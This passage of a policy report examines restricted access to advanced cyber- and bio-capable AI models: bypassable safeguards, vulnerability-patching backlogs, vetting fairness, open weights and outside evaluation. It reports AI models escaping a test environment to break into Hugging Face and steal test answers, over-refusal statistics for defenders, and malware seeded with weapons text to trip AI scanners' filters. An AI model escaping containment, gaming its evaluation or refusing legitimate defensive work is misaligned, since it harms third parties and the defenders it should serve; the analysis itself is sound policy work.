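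Anthropic has another classifier for requests that would help build frontier models, for example by designing the systems used to train them. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic reasoned that the terms alone would mostly restrain companies willing to obey them. These measures can slow copying and may leave a rival with a worse model, but they cannot undo a copy that already exists.

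### Going elsewhere

A misuser may find it easier to switch to another developer's model. In FAR.AI's July tests, for example, the safeguards on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were cheap to bypass, while those on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. People who own or can rent suitable hardware can also run an open-weight model without outside monitoring.

The best restricted models are still improving quickly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware. Astra's success rate on hard challenges was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges, and Astra never broke into a fully hardened target.

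| Model | Who can use its full cyber skills | Results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Anyone | July: full control in none of 41 ExploitBench tasks, against an average of 20 for leading models |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone, since November | December: comparable to Mythos 5 on simulated networks |
| GPT-6 Astra | Vetted users | September: 86 of 226 challenges on Irregular's FrontierCyber, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
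| GPT-6 Cyber | Specially approved organisations | November: 61% on CyScenarioBench |
| Mythos 5.2 | Vetted users | November: 76.3% on CyScenarioBench |

The table shows that the restricted models have improved since Mythos 5, the model that Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with. The results do not give a single ranking, however. Each developer's CyScenarioBench score comes from a different set of tasks, so Mythos 5.2 is not necessarily better than GPT-6 Cyber, and Anthropic's comparison includes no open-weight model.

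A model as capable as Mythos 5 may be enough for many criminals. In June, AISI judged that Mythos 5 could attack small company networks with weak security if the attacker already had access to them. AISI's test networks had no defenders responding to the attack, so a well-run security team might still stop it. But criminals no longer need Anthropic's approval to get this kind of help, so the controls on Mythos 5 could only delay such attacks.

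Developers also stop seeing misusers who switch to an open-weight model. Strict safeguards on hosted models could therefore reduce the misuse developers see more than total misuse.

### Why success is hard to measure

Attackers already use AI agents in real operations, such as the one against roughly 50 organisations that Anthropic documented in September. The number of published cases is a minimum, because developers can report only the misuse they detect.

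The number of accounts a developer bans is also hard to interpret. Suppose it bans 100 accounts for cyber misuse one month and 200 the next. Misuse may have doubled, the developer may have got better at finding it, or one criminal may have opened another 100 accounts. Some of the accounts may have belonged to honest security testers. A fall in bans could mean that the developer deterred attackers or that they learned to avoid detection.

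People who give up when they see an identity check, or who never try because they have heard that the safeguards are strong, leave no record of what they had planned. This deterrence may be one of the controls' main benefits, but it would not appear in any count of blocked requests.

Most of the figures come from the developers, who want customers and governments to trust their safeguards. Many of the outside testers worked under contract to the developers. The results may still be accurate, and both Anthropic and OpenAI published findings unflattering to their own systems. But the developers chose most of the tasks and decided which failures were serious. AISI chose its own approach, so its partial success against Fable 5 is especially informative.

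Better evidence could come from investigations of actual attacks. When the police seize an attacker's computer, they could record which models the attacker used and which refused to help. If attackers often failed with hosted models before turning to open ones, investigators could estimate how long the controls had delayed them. If most went straight to an open model, it would be harder to tell whether the controls had deterred them from using hosted models or had not affected their choice.

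## How much do defenders and researchers gain?

Developers justify restricted release partly by saying it gives trusted users time to repair software or do research before attackers have an equally good model. For Claude Mythos 5, much of that time had run out by November 2026, when an open-weight model about as skilled at network attacks became available. The value of the head start depends on what defenders did with it.

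### What Glasswing's partners found

By 22 May, about six weeks after Project Glasswing began, its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software, according to Anthropic. Most had each found hundreds, and several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic does not seem to have published a newer total for the partners.

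Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found about 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical severity. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly available model.

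The Firefox figure is stronger evidence of benefit than Cloudflare's 2,000 or the partners' 10,000, because Mozilla had fixed the Firefox flaws. The other two figures are counts of flaws found, and a flaw remains useful to attackers until someone fixes it.

### From suspected flaw to installed patch

Anthropic has published much more about its separate scan of open-source projects. Its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) counts findings at each stage, from the model first flagging a possible vulnerability to its repair. The table combines the November figures with those from May. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded some of the May figures at the time. *Maintainers* are the people who look after a project's code.

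| Stage | What Anthropic counts | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected | Every distinct crash or possible flaw that Claude reported, before any check | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | Findings that outside security firms have checked | No comparable figure | 6,376 |
| Confirmed | Findings that the firms judged to be real | No comparable figure | 6,009 |
| Disclosed | Findings reported privately to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
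| Patched | Reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix | 97 | 629 |
| Installed | Not counted | – | – |

The security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. That rate may not hold for the other 31,590, because Anthropic sends the findings that look most serious for review first. The confirmed findings also include duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

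Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 disclosed findings directly to maintainers without this review, sometimes at their request, and some of these may be false alarms. Only the other 1,862 came through the security firms, so as many as 4,100 confirmed findings may not have reached anyone who could fix them.

The severity ratings also need caution. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude had rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while the maintainers had given those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings. As of May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings the model had rated serious and judged 62.4% to be both real and serious. If the partners' total of 10,000 relies on similar ratings, the number of dangerous flaws could be much smaller. However, the partners know their own code well and may have corrected the ratings.

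The totals are approximate. Garrity noticed that the dashboard counted 421 patched findings while Anthropic's detailed ledger marked only 202 as fixed. In November, Anthropic lowered several totals after finding that many of its reports were duplicates.

### Why patching fell behind

A model can cheaply search a large project for flaws, but people do most of the work that follows. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, check that nobody has already fixed it and write a report. A maintainer then has to fix it without breaking the software for its users. Anthropic found that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Many maintainers were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

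The dashboard shows how quickly a backlog can build up. In the 164 days between the two sets of figures, Anthropic disclosed another 3,491 findings and maintainers patched 532. That is about 149 new reports and 23 patches a week. The number of reported but unpatched findings rose from 1,499 to 4,458. If Anthropic stopped reporting now, maintainers working at the same pace would need almost four years to clear the backlog.

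The real gap between reports and patches is probably somewhat smaller, because some reports are false alarms or describe flaws that do not need fixing, and Anthropic may miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement. Even so, a sixfold increase in patches did not keep up with a threefold increase in reports, because there were far more reports to begin with.

An invented example shows how this affects a head start. Suppose a model finds 50 flaws a month in a volunteer project, the maintainers can patch 10 a month, and users take two months to install each patch. After six months, attackers get an equally good model. The first row of the table shows the result, and each other row changes one assumption.

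| Situation | Flaws found | Patched in time | Installed in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 300 | 60 | 40 |
| The model finds flaws twice as fast | 600 | 60 | 40 |
| Maintainers patch twice as fast | 300 | 120 | 80 |
| Users install patches in one month | 300 | 60 | 50 |
| Attackers catch up after two months | 100 | 20 | 0 |

Finding flaws faster does not protect anyone here, because the maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. In the last row the head start is wasted, because the maintainers have patched 20 flaws but no user has installed a patch by the time the attackers get their model.

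In the example, every flaw counts equally. Maintainers who can identify the worst flaws and fix them first will get more from the same six months, so accurate severity ratings are valuable.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Two flaws in PHP, the programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, show how a head start can end. Attackers could use them to run commands on other people's web servers. The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, had known about one of them since a security audit in 2024. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that its engineers could not agree on a repair. Every option risked breaking other software, and nobody knew how to take over a server with the flaw, so the work repeatedly stalled.

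In 2026, the foundation got PHP into Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme, and the security firm Calif began an audit. Barnes (2026) recounts in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that Calif soon asked for an urgent meeting because it had a working exploit. OpenAI and the security firm Wiz reported more ways to attack the same weakness.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
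| 11 August | Calif reports the flaws, and fixing them becomes the foundation's top priority |
| 17 October | First known attempt to attack a server through the flaws |
| 19 October | Rumours about the flaws spread on social media |
| 21 October | The foundation releases the patches a day earlier than planned, and mass attack attempts soon follow |

Defenders therefore had 71 days between the report and the patch. They needed much of that time because the same mistake could occur in many parts of PHP's code, and missing one instance would have meant another emergency release. The PHP project also publishes only source code, which distributors such as Red Hat and Debian have to package before most server operators can install it. The foundation gave these distributors the patch in advance and helped firewall companies such as Cloudflare prepare rules to protect sites that would not update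 at once.

The secrecy broke down at the end. Calif posted a video of its exploit by mistake, and copies kept circulating after it deleted the original. On 21 October, Chainguard, one of the companies with early access to the patch, published its repaired software more than six hours before the agreed time. Attackers could then compare the old and new versions to see what had changed. Volker Dusch, who worked on the fixes, told Barnes that people can now turn a patch into an exploit much faster.

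Chainguard's chief executive said that reports of exploits had justified acting before the embargo ended. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports do not hold up. Dusch found that several exploits shown on social media worked only against a specially altered copy of PHP. However, InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reported that Amazon had recorded an attack attempt four days before the patches. That was two days before the public rumours, so someone may have heard about the flaws privately or found them independently. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported that mass activity began shortly after the release.

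The patches also could not reach everyone. At least 758,000 of the 5.1 million internet addresses that researchers identified as running PHP used versions too old for regular updates. Greig cites an estimate from the security group Cisco Talos that about half of vulnerable systems might never be patched. The foundation's team helped adapt the repair for some unsupported versions, but operators of those systems still had to install it.

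Even so, Whittaker (2026) concluded in *PHP had a rough week for security* that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. It is hard to tell how much harm the 71 days prevented, because the flaws may have been harder to exploit than people feared. It is also unclear whether Calif needed a restricted model to find them. The episode is therefore better evidence for giving defenders private warning than for any particular access programme.

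### Staff, money and tools

The PHP Foundation could respond quickly in August because it employed three developers who knew the relevant code and could drop their other work. Many open-source projects have only volunteers, and a volunteer with a full-time job may not get to a serious report until the weekend, even if a very good model wrote it.

Companies that repair their own code can move much faster than open-source projects. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security in the spring, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The open-source scan had led to 97 patches by 22 May. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to companies having their own staff make the repairs, without needing to coordinate with outside volunteers.

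Funding for running a model is easier to get than funding for people. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, far less than the credits it offered Glasswing partners for using Claude. In August, it announced another $35 million in credits for open-source security. Credits can help with patching, since many Glasswing partners use Claude to draft repairs as well as find flaws, but they cannot be used to pay maintainers to review the drafts.

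The PHP Foundation drew a similar lesson from its own two-year delay. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the foundation wants the companies that run on PHP to pay for PHP's security. Anthropic has also accepted that access is not enough. When it expanded Glasswing in June, it said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the patches. Its later programme for critical infrastructure sends engineers along with the models.

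### Would another model have done as well?

Restricted access is worth more if the restricted model can do something public models cannot. Epoch AI's June review of Mythos Preview found a real jump in its ability to exploit flaws but an unclear gain in its ability to find them.

Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index to measure how well models exploit flaws. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was only two to three months ahead. According to Epoch AI, some people had considered the two models equal because some early tests used a weaker version of Mythos Preview than Glasswing partners received, and others were so easy that both models scored near the maximum. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

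No benchmark for finding flaws was hard enough to separate the best models, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws publicly recorded for 21 major organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations had also begun spending much more on looking for flaws, helped by Anthropic's credits. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same ones.

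The open-source tool curl provides a small test of this. Its developers had already checked its code with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then produced five reports, but only one described a real vulnerability, which was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had. This suggests that earlier tools were already good, but curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left for any model to find.

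Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in this area was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. That would save time for the people who check reports. The model's skill at exploitation also helps, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Garrity's figures make the advantage in judging severity less certain, but a model can overrate every flaw and still rank them in roughly the right order.

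Nobody has compared defenders' results under restricted access with what the same teams could do using the best public model, given the same budget and time, which would show how much restricted access helped. Mozilla's results come closest, but it used the two models on different versions of Firefox and may not have searched equally hard each time. By August, defenders also had Claude Opus 5, a public model that found flaws about as often as Mythos 5 in Anthropic's tests.

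Some defenders fixed flaws without Glasswing. Garrity counted 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck also describes a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the security startup AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic's report.

A developer could run the comparison when it has more qualified applicants than it can admit. It could admit some by lottery, leave the rest with its best public model for three months, and count the serious flaws each group fixed. The applicants would lose little, since many have to wait anyway.

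A lottery could not show what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Many more companies could have searched their own code, and those with enough staff would have fixed more flaws. Volunteer maintainers would mostly have received more reports. Attackers would have been able to use the model to write exploits, the task where its lead over public models was clearest. How much defenders would have gained from open release therefore depends heavily on how many of them had staff ready to fix flaws.

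### Gains in biology

There is much less evidence about what vetted biologists have gained. Approved companies have had access to OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind since April, and the first members of Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program had access to Mythos 5.1 by the start of September. Anthropic publishes a count for software flaws, but neither developer seems to have published one for what these scientists have achieved.

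Test results such as Mythos 5.1's on RNA design suggest that the models could be useful. But a promising design still has to work in a laboratory, and a new drug usually takes years of further testing. Even GPT-Rosalind has been available for only about eight months, too short a time to judge the programmes by their discoveries.

Biology has a randomised trial, but it studied beginners, not vetted scientists. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants attempted real laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic code. Such a trial helps show how much danger a restriction on AI help with biology prevents, because it measures what an unskilled person gains from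 a model.

Only 5.2% of the group with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better at some individual tasks. For instance, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, which is suggestive but not conclusive. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling.

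These results are good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. They do not rule out a smaller effect, because so few people in either group completed the core tasks that a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate.

The trial also cannot show how much newer models help. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as if it had reached CB-1, the company's threshold for help with known weapons, but it based that judgement mostly on tests of the model rather than on studies of people doing laboratory work. The trial results are weak evidence of how much professionals would gain, because they already have the practical skills that beginners lack. An experienced virologist may be able to use a suggestion that a beginner could not carry out, so the same model could help a vetted laboratory much more than it helped the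 people in this trial.

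## What is lost in openness, usefulness and fairness?

Access controls also burden people who have done nothing wrong. Safeguards interrupt their work, vetting turns some of them away, and outsiders can't check developers' claims about models they aren't allowed to use. Some critics want faster and fairer vetting, while others want developers to stop dividing users into tiers.

### Blocked during a real attack

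In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the best-known website for sharing open-weight models. It got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff set out to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and exploit code. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own servers, and it helped them do in hours what would usually take days.

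Hugging Face complained that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It could work around the problem because it had the staff and hardware to run a large model itself, which a small hospital probably would not have.

The intruders were OpenAI's own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with the usual refusals switched off. According to WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, they escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. WWT, a technology services company, argues that blanket refusals on hosted models do little to stop determined attackers but reliably obstruct defenders. The incident also shows why developers want refusals, since models without them broke into a real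 company. But it is poor evidence of how well controls on customers stop attackers, because the intruders were not customers.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* provides broader evidence from 2,390 real requests made during a competition in which student teams defend computer networks. Models refused requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral language. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of requests about malware analysis. They were also more likely to refuse when told that the work was authorised. A model has good reason not to rely on a claim it can't verify, but honest users should not be refused more often for making one. These refusals came from the models' safety training, so the percentages do not show how often the newer account-dependent classifiers block defenders.

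Attackers can also cause refusals on purpose. WWT describes malware to which attackers have added text about making weapons. The text does nothing in the program, but an AI scanner that reads it may trigger its own safety filter and stop examining the file. Vetting security teams may not solve this, because Anthropic relaxes only its cybersecurity safeguards for approved teams, so a passage about biological weapons could still block an approved malware analyst.

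When Anthropic expanded its verification programme in October, it acknowledged that its public models have conservative safeguards that "block most cyber work". To address this, it is giving vetted defenders more access and continuing to reduce false positives, which have fallen a lot since June. WWT advises every company that defends software to get at least one approved account before its next incident.

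That advice helps a company that plans ahead, but not one that discovers an intruder before it has applied, because the target for a decision is two days even at Anthropic's lowest tier. Approved users also run into some blocks, so companies that were left out are not the only ones complaining. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of a Glasswing launch partner, calls this friction the "safety penalty" and advises companies to track how often their models refuse.

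### Who passes the checks

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that "the little guy tends to lose" when a company or regulator decides who gets access. It points out that Glasswing favoured large, well-known companies and that many of the same companies were among the first users of GPT-5.5-Cyber.

The published rules are more open than that at the lowest level. An independent researcher or volunteer maintainer can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access with a government ID and a description of the work. The higher tiers favour organisations that already have the right paperwork. To get Red Team Access, a company's own testing team needs proof of a security programme. Anthropic accepts the cybersecurity section of an annual report, a current ISO 27001 certificate, a SOC 2 Type II audit report, or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year.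 A large listed company may already have all four, but a charity hospital without any would have to pay for an audit or run a paid bug bounty for a year to qualify.

Some of the evidence is also easier to get in rich countries. Anthropic gives three examples of accreditations for testing firms, and two of them, CHECK and FedRAMP 3PAO, belong to British and American government schemes. A firm in Kenya has fewer ready-made ways to qualify, though it could still use the longer route for small firms.

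Individuals face smaller obstacles. Those on Anthropic's cheapest paid plan must buy extra credits to use Mythos models. OpenAI does not offer its cyber programme in every region, and it requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key. These costs are trivial for a bank, but not for a student who finds bugs in her spare time.

Access was at first much narrower than today's rules allow. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) described the first Glasswing partners as heavily weighted towards large US firms. The June expansion was broader, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a report that NATO had also received access.

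Organisations outside the Glasswing programme missed a large benefit. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). This count is newer and broader than Anthropic's May count of 10,000 serious flaws. It comes from a survey of only some partners, so Anthropic thinks the real number is much higher.

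Early partners also keep an advantage, because existing Glasswing members move into Specialized Access, the highest tier. Anthropic has not said whether they had to meet the standard it sets for new applicants.

The best defence of starting with large companies is that their software is so widely used that even a clinic in Malawi benefits when Google fixes a flaw in Chrome. But if the clinic commissioned its own patient database, Glasswing partners are unlikely to examine it.

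An overall acceptance rate can hide this kind of unfairness. The earlier vetting example assumed that checks admit 80% of honest users. Suppose 700 of every 1,000 honest applicants work for large organisations and the other 300 are independent or work for small ones. If the checks admit 98% of the first group and 38% of the second, they admit 686 + 114 = 800 people, which is still 80%. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to publish acceptance rates by size of organisation or by country, so outsiders cannot tell how close the real figures are to these invented ones.

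### A few companies as gatekeepers

A developer that vets its own users can shut out a defender by mistake, and the defender may have no way to challenge the decision. OpenAI does not let its support staff overrule a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also admitted that it had removed some individual members of Daybreak Blue because of a technical problem in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

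In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher reports that Anthropic approved them instantly but OpenAI's check kept failing. Someone in another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, reports losing access after one day without explanation. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user who had had access since April reports needing to move to a new account because OpenAI's new security setting did not work with their employer's email address. The new account then failed verification. These accounts are unconfirmed and come from people with a reason to complain, and satisfied users rarely post. Still, they are consistent with OpenAI's description of its error and of what its support staff can do.

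The larger worry is that developers might favour their business partners. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and supply it with computing power, and both were among the first to get Mythos Preview. But they also run software that billions of people depend on, so an impartial committee would probably have chosen them too. A better test would be how Anthropic treats an application from a critically important organisation that competes with it, or from a major customer with little to protect. Outsiders can't run that test because developers do not publish the applications they reject.

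Approval also has value for the companies that get it. Lagonsin (2026) covered one security company's approval as business news in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*.

R Street Institute concludes that the market should decide who gets these tools. In its example, a bank and an attacker have the same model, and the bank has the advantage because it can scan its own source code directly and fix a flaw permanently. That is true of a bank with plenty of engineers, but much less true of a volunteer project with a two-year backlog, or of open-source code that the attacker can also read. A market also allocates access by ability to pay, which would not help many of the small defenders R Street worries about.

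Someone has to decide who gets access, even if the decision is to let everyone in, so the question is what rules they have to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish criteria, and OpenAI says that a purchase alone does not guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. Published criteria make favouritism harder to hide, but both companies still write the rules, judge the applications and profit from the product.

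### The argument over open weights

Hugging Face's experience illustrates much of the case for open weights. No provider could refuse the company's requests, and the attacker's data and the stolen credentials stayed on its servers. Toh and Jain want to keep frontier weights off the open internet, but they list many benefits of publishing weights. People can adapt a model to languages that large developers neglect, reproduce each other's research, audit the model independently, and rely less on a handful of suppliers.

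Organisations that run a downloaded model on their own servers are also safe from a sudden cut-off. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early users, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview after the US government's June order, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access.

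R Street adds that restrictions achieve little if open models can already do the work. It cites tests by Aisle in which small open models, one costing $0.11 per million tokens, detected a flaw that Mythos Preview had found. But as in similar tests, the models did not have to search a whole operating system for the flaw.

The main argument against publishing a frontier model's weights is that nobody can undo it. Toh and Jain add that tests of the published model may not apply to the versions people use. Others can retrain the model, merge it with another or build it into an agent. Each version may behave differently, and could be dangerous even if the original passed every safety test.

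An invented example shows why being able to wait is valuable. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that its model is fairly harmless and a 10% chance that it is dangerous. Publishing the weights of a harmless model would do 5 points more good a month than hosting it, while publishing those of a dangerous model would do 40 points of harm a month. The expected gain from publishing now is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 40 = 0.5 points a month, or 6 points over a year. If three months of hosting would show which kind of model it is, the developer could wait and publish only a harmless one. The expected gain over the remaining nine months would then be 0.9 × 5 × 9 = 40.5 points.

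The advantage of waiting depends on the developer learning something during those three months. Otherwise, waiting would only reduce the expected gain from 6 points to 4.5. Waiting also prevents little harm if a rival publishes an equally capable model in the second month.

Some open-weight developers do respond to these risks, as Moonshot did with its changes to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Hugging Face, which Toh and Jain list with Meta and Nvidia among the companies that favour openness, said that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It recommended that defenders prepare a capable model they can run themselves. Defenders could do this even if access to the strongest hosted models were restricted, as long as the open models were good enough for the job.

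A 2024 US government review cited by Toh and Jain found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended watching for new risks. Open-weight models now match systems that developers considered too dangerous for general release only months ago. This strengthens the case for restriction, but defenders can also get much more from open models than they could in 2024. Under the marginal test, the case for keeping weights private is strong only for a model that is clearly more capable than any that people can download.

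### Claims that outsiders cannot test

When Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release, most researchers had to take its word for it. Ee and Kraprayoon support managed access but acknowledge that it makes such claims hard to verify. A developer could exaggerate a danger to advertise its model, or understate one to get a release approved, and outsiders would have trouble telling either from an honest mistake.

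Britain's AI Security Institute was an important exception. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get Mythos Preview for safety testing, and that it published its findings six days after the announcement. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. This confirmed that the model was unusually capable, at least against the poorly protected systems used in the tests.

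That kind of access depends on the developer's goodwill. Anthropic did not give the institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its September release, although it gave access to comparable US organisations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called this a "worrying precedent". Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that governments should make independent testing mandatory. One refusal does not establish a policy, and the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days earlier. But an evaluator may hesitate to publish harsh results if the developer can leave it out of the next round, even if nobody threatens to do so.

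University researchers usually have even less access. An academic with Defense Access can use a Mythos model but cannot have it write exploits, so they cannot check Anthropic's most important claim about it.

Even a researcher who gets access to a model may not be able to repeat an experiment after a newer version replaces it. Charnock and colleagues recommend keeping older versions available to evaluators. Otherwise, if two teams get different results three months apart, they may not know whether one made a mistake or the model changed. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, whereas commercial and political pressure may push developers to give less.

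### Identity documents and surveillance

A user who wants fewer safeguards has to reveal more. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as giving security specialists models without the usual filters in exchange for closer monitoring. Developers and their contractors collect passports, selfies, employers' names and descriptions of sensitive work.

A leak of face scans would be serious because people can't change their faces the way they can change a stolen password. A leaked list of approved users would also show criminals whose accounts were worth stealing. Identity checks are an obstacle for researchers who work under a pseudonym, for instance because they investigate criminal gangs or live under a government that punishes people for reporting flaws.

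The Blaze also reported that researchers claimed to have found exposed code from Persona, which checks identities for OpenAI. The code described 269 checks on a person, including facial recognition. Another critical account, on longform.social, acknowledges that nobody has proved a connection between OpenAI's identity checks and Persona's separate service for governments. The allegations don't establish that anyone misused applicants' data, though they do show how little applicants know about what happens to it.

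Developers can reasonably reply that they can't vet anonymous people. Banks also ask for a passport, and a customer who only wants help with ordinary coding can avoid the check by using the public model. But a developer doesn't need to keep a copy of the passport for as long as the account exists. It could store only the result and date of the check, and publish how soon its contractor deletes the rest.

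### What the proposed remedies would fix

| Remedy | Objection it meets best | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Arbitrary or biased decisions | Good defenders who lack the required documents |
| Deadlines and appeals | Long waits and mistaken rejections | Emergencies that end before a decision arrives |
| An independent vetting body | Private power and conflicts of interest | Privacy, unless the body keeps very little data |
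| Access for evaluators | Claims that outsiders cannot test | The complaints of ordinary users |
| Expiry dates on restrictions | Usefulness lost for longer than necessary | Unequal access until the date arrives |
| Subsidised access | Small defenders' lack of money | Their lack of staff, and their dependence on the developer |

None of these would protect customers from a sudden cut-off. For that, they need a second supplier or a model they can run themselves.

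Anthropic now tells rejected applicants that they can try again after seven days. This helps applicants who have better evidence, but not those whose evidence the reviewer misread. An appeal would help them only if the person hearing it could change the result. Developers have some reason not to explain every rejection, because criminals would learn what to fix. But they could still give a general reason, such as an unreadable document or insufficient proof of security work. Honest applicants could act on that, and criminals would learn little from it that isn't already in the published criteria.

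Toh and Jain favour an independent body that would define access levels and the evidence each one requires, as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical standards for the internet. The body could go further and vet applicants itself. The researcher who passed Anthropic's check and failed OpenAI's would then need only one decision, and developers would need to see only the result, not the researcher's passport. However, a mistaken rejection could shut a person out of every restricted model at once, and a single store of identity documents would be an attractive target. Several accredited vetting bodies would be safer, with developers free to accept approval from any of them.

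Charnock and colleagues suggest matching evaluators' access to how much a model has changed. Basic access might be enough for a minor update, while a step change in capability would justify access to the model's internals and comprehensive information about it. Such a rule would make it harder for a developer to give an institute one model and withhold the next without explanation.

Expiry dates on restrictions work better when they depend on events as well as the calendar. Ee and Kraprayoon treat restricted access as a temporary buffer that needs an exit strategy. A developer could promise to review each restriction every six months, and also whenever an open-weight model matches the restricted capability in independent tests. Under that rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro's December results would prompt a review of Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos 5-level network attacks. They would not justify lifting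 the restrictions on exploit writing, because Moonshot deliberately weakened that capability in its model. The developer would have to explain why it kept a restriction, whereas today users have to argue for removing it.

Subsidies are the most direct help for small defenders, but current ones are modest. Hoodline (2026) reported that Anthropic offered US state and local governments $15 million in credits and support, with $100,000 in credits for each eligible body. If all the money went on credits, it would cover 150 bodies, while the US has tens of thousands of local governments. Anthropic's free scans give open-source volunteers the results without requiring them to operate a restricted model.

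Ee and Kraprayoon argue that credits are not enough for hospitals and utilities, which need tools that fit their equipment, and engineers who can install them. They cite a US government programme spending more than $40 million on automated tools to find and patch flaws in hospital systems. One of its teams is building a digital replica of a hospital's network so engineers can test patches without risking the equipment that patients depend on.
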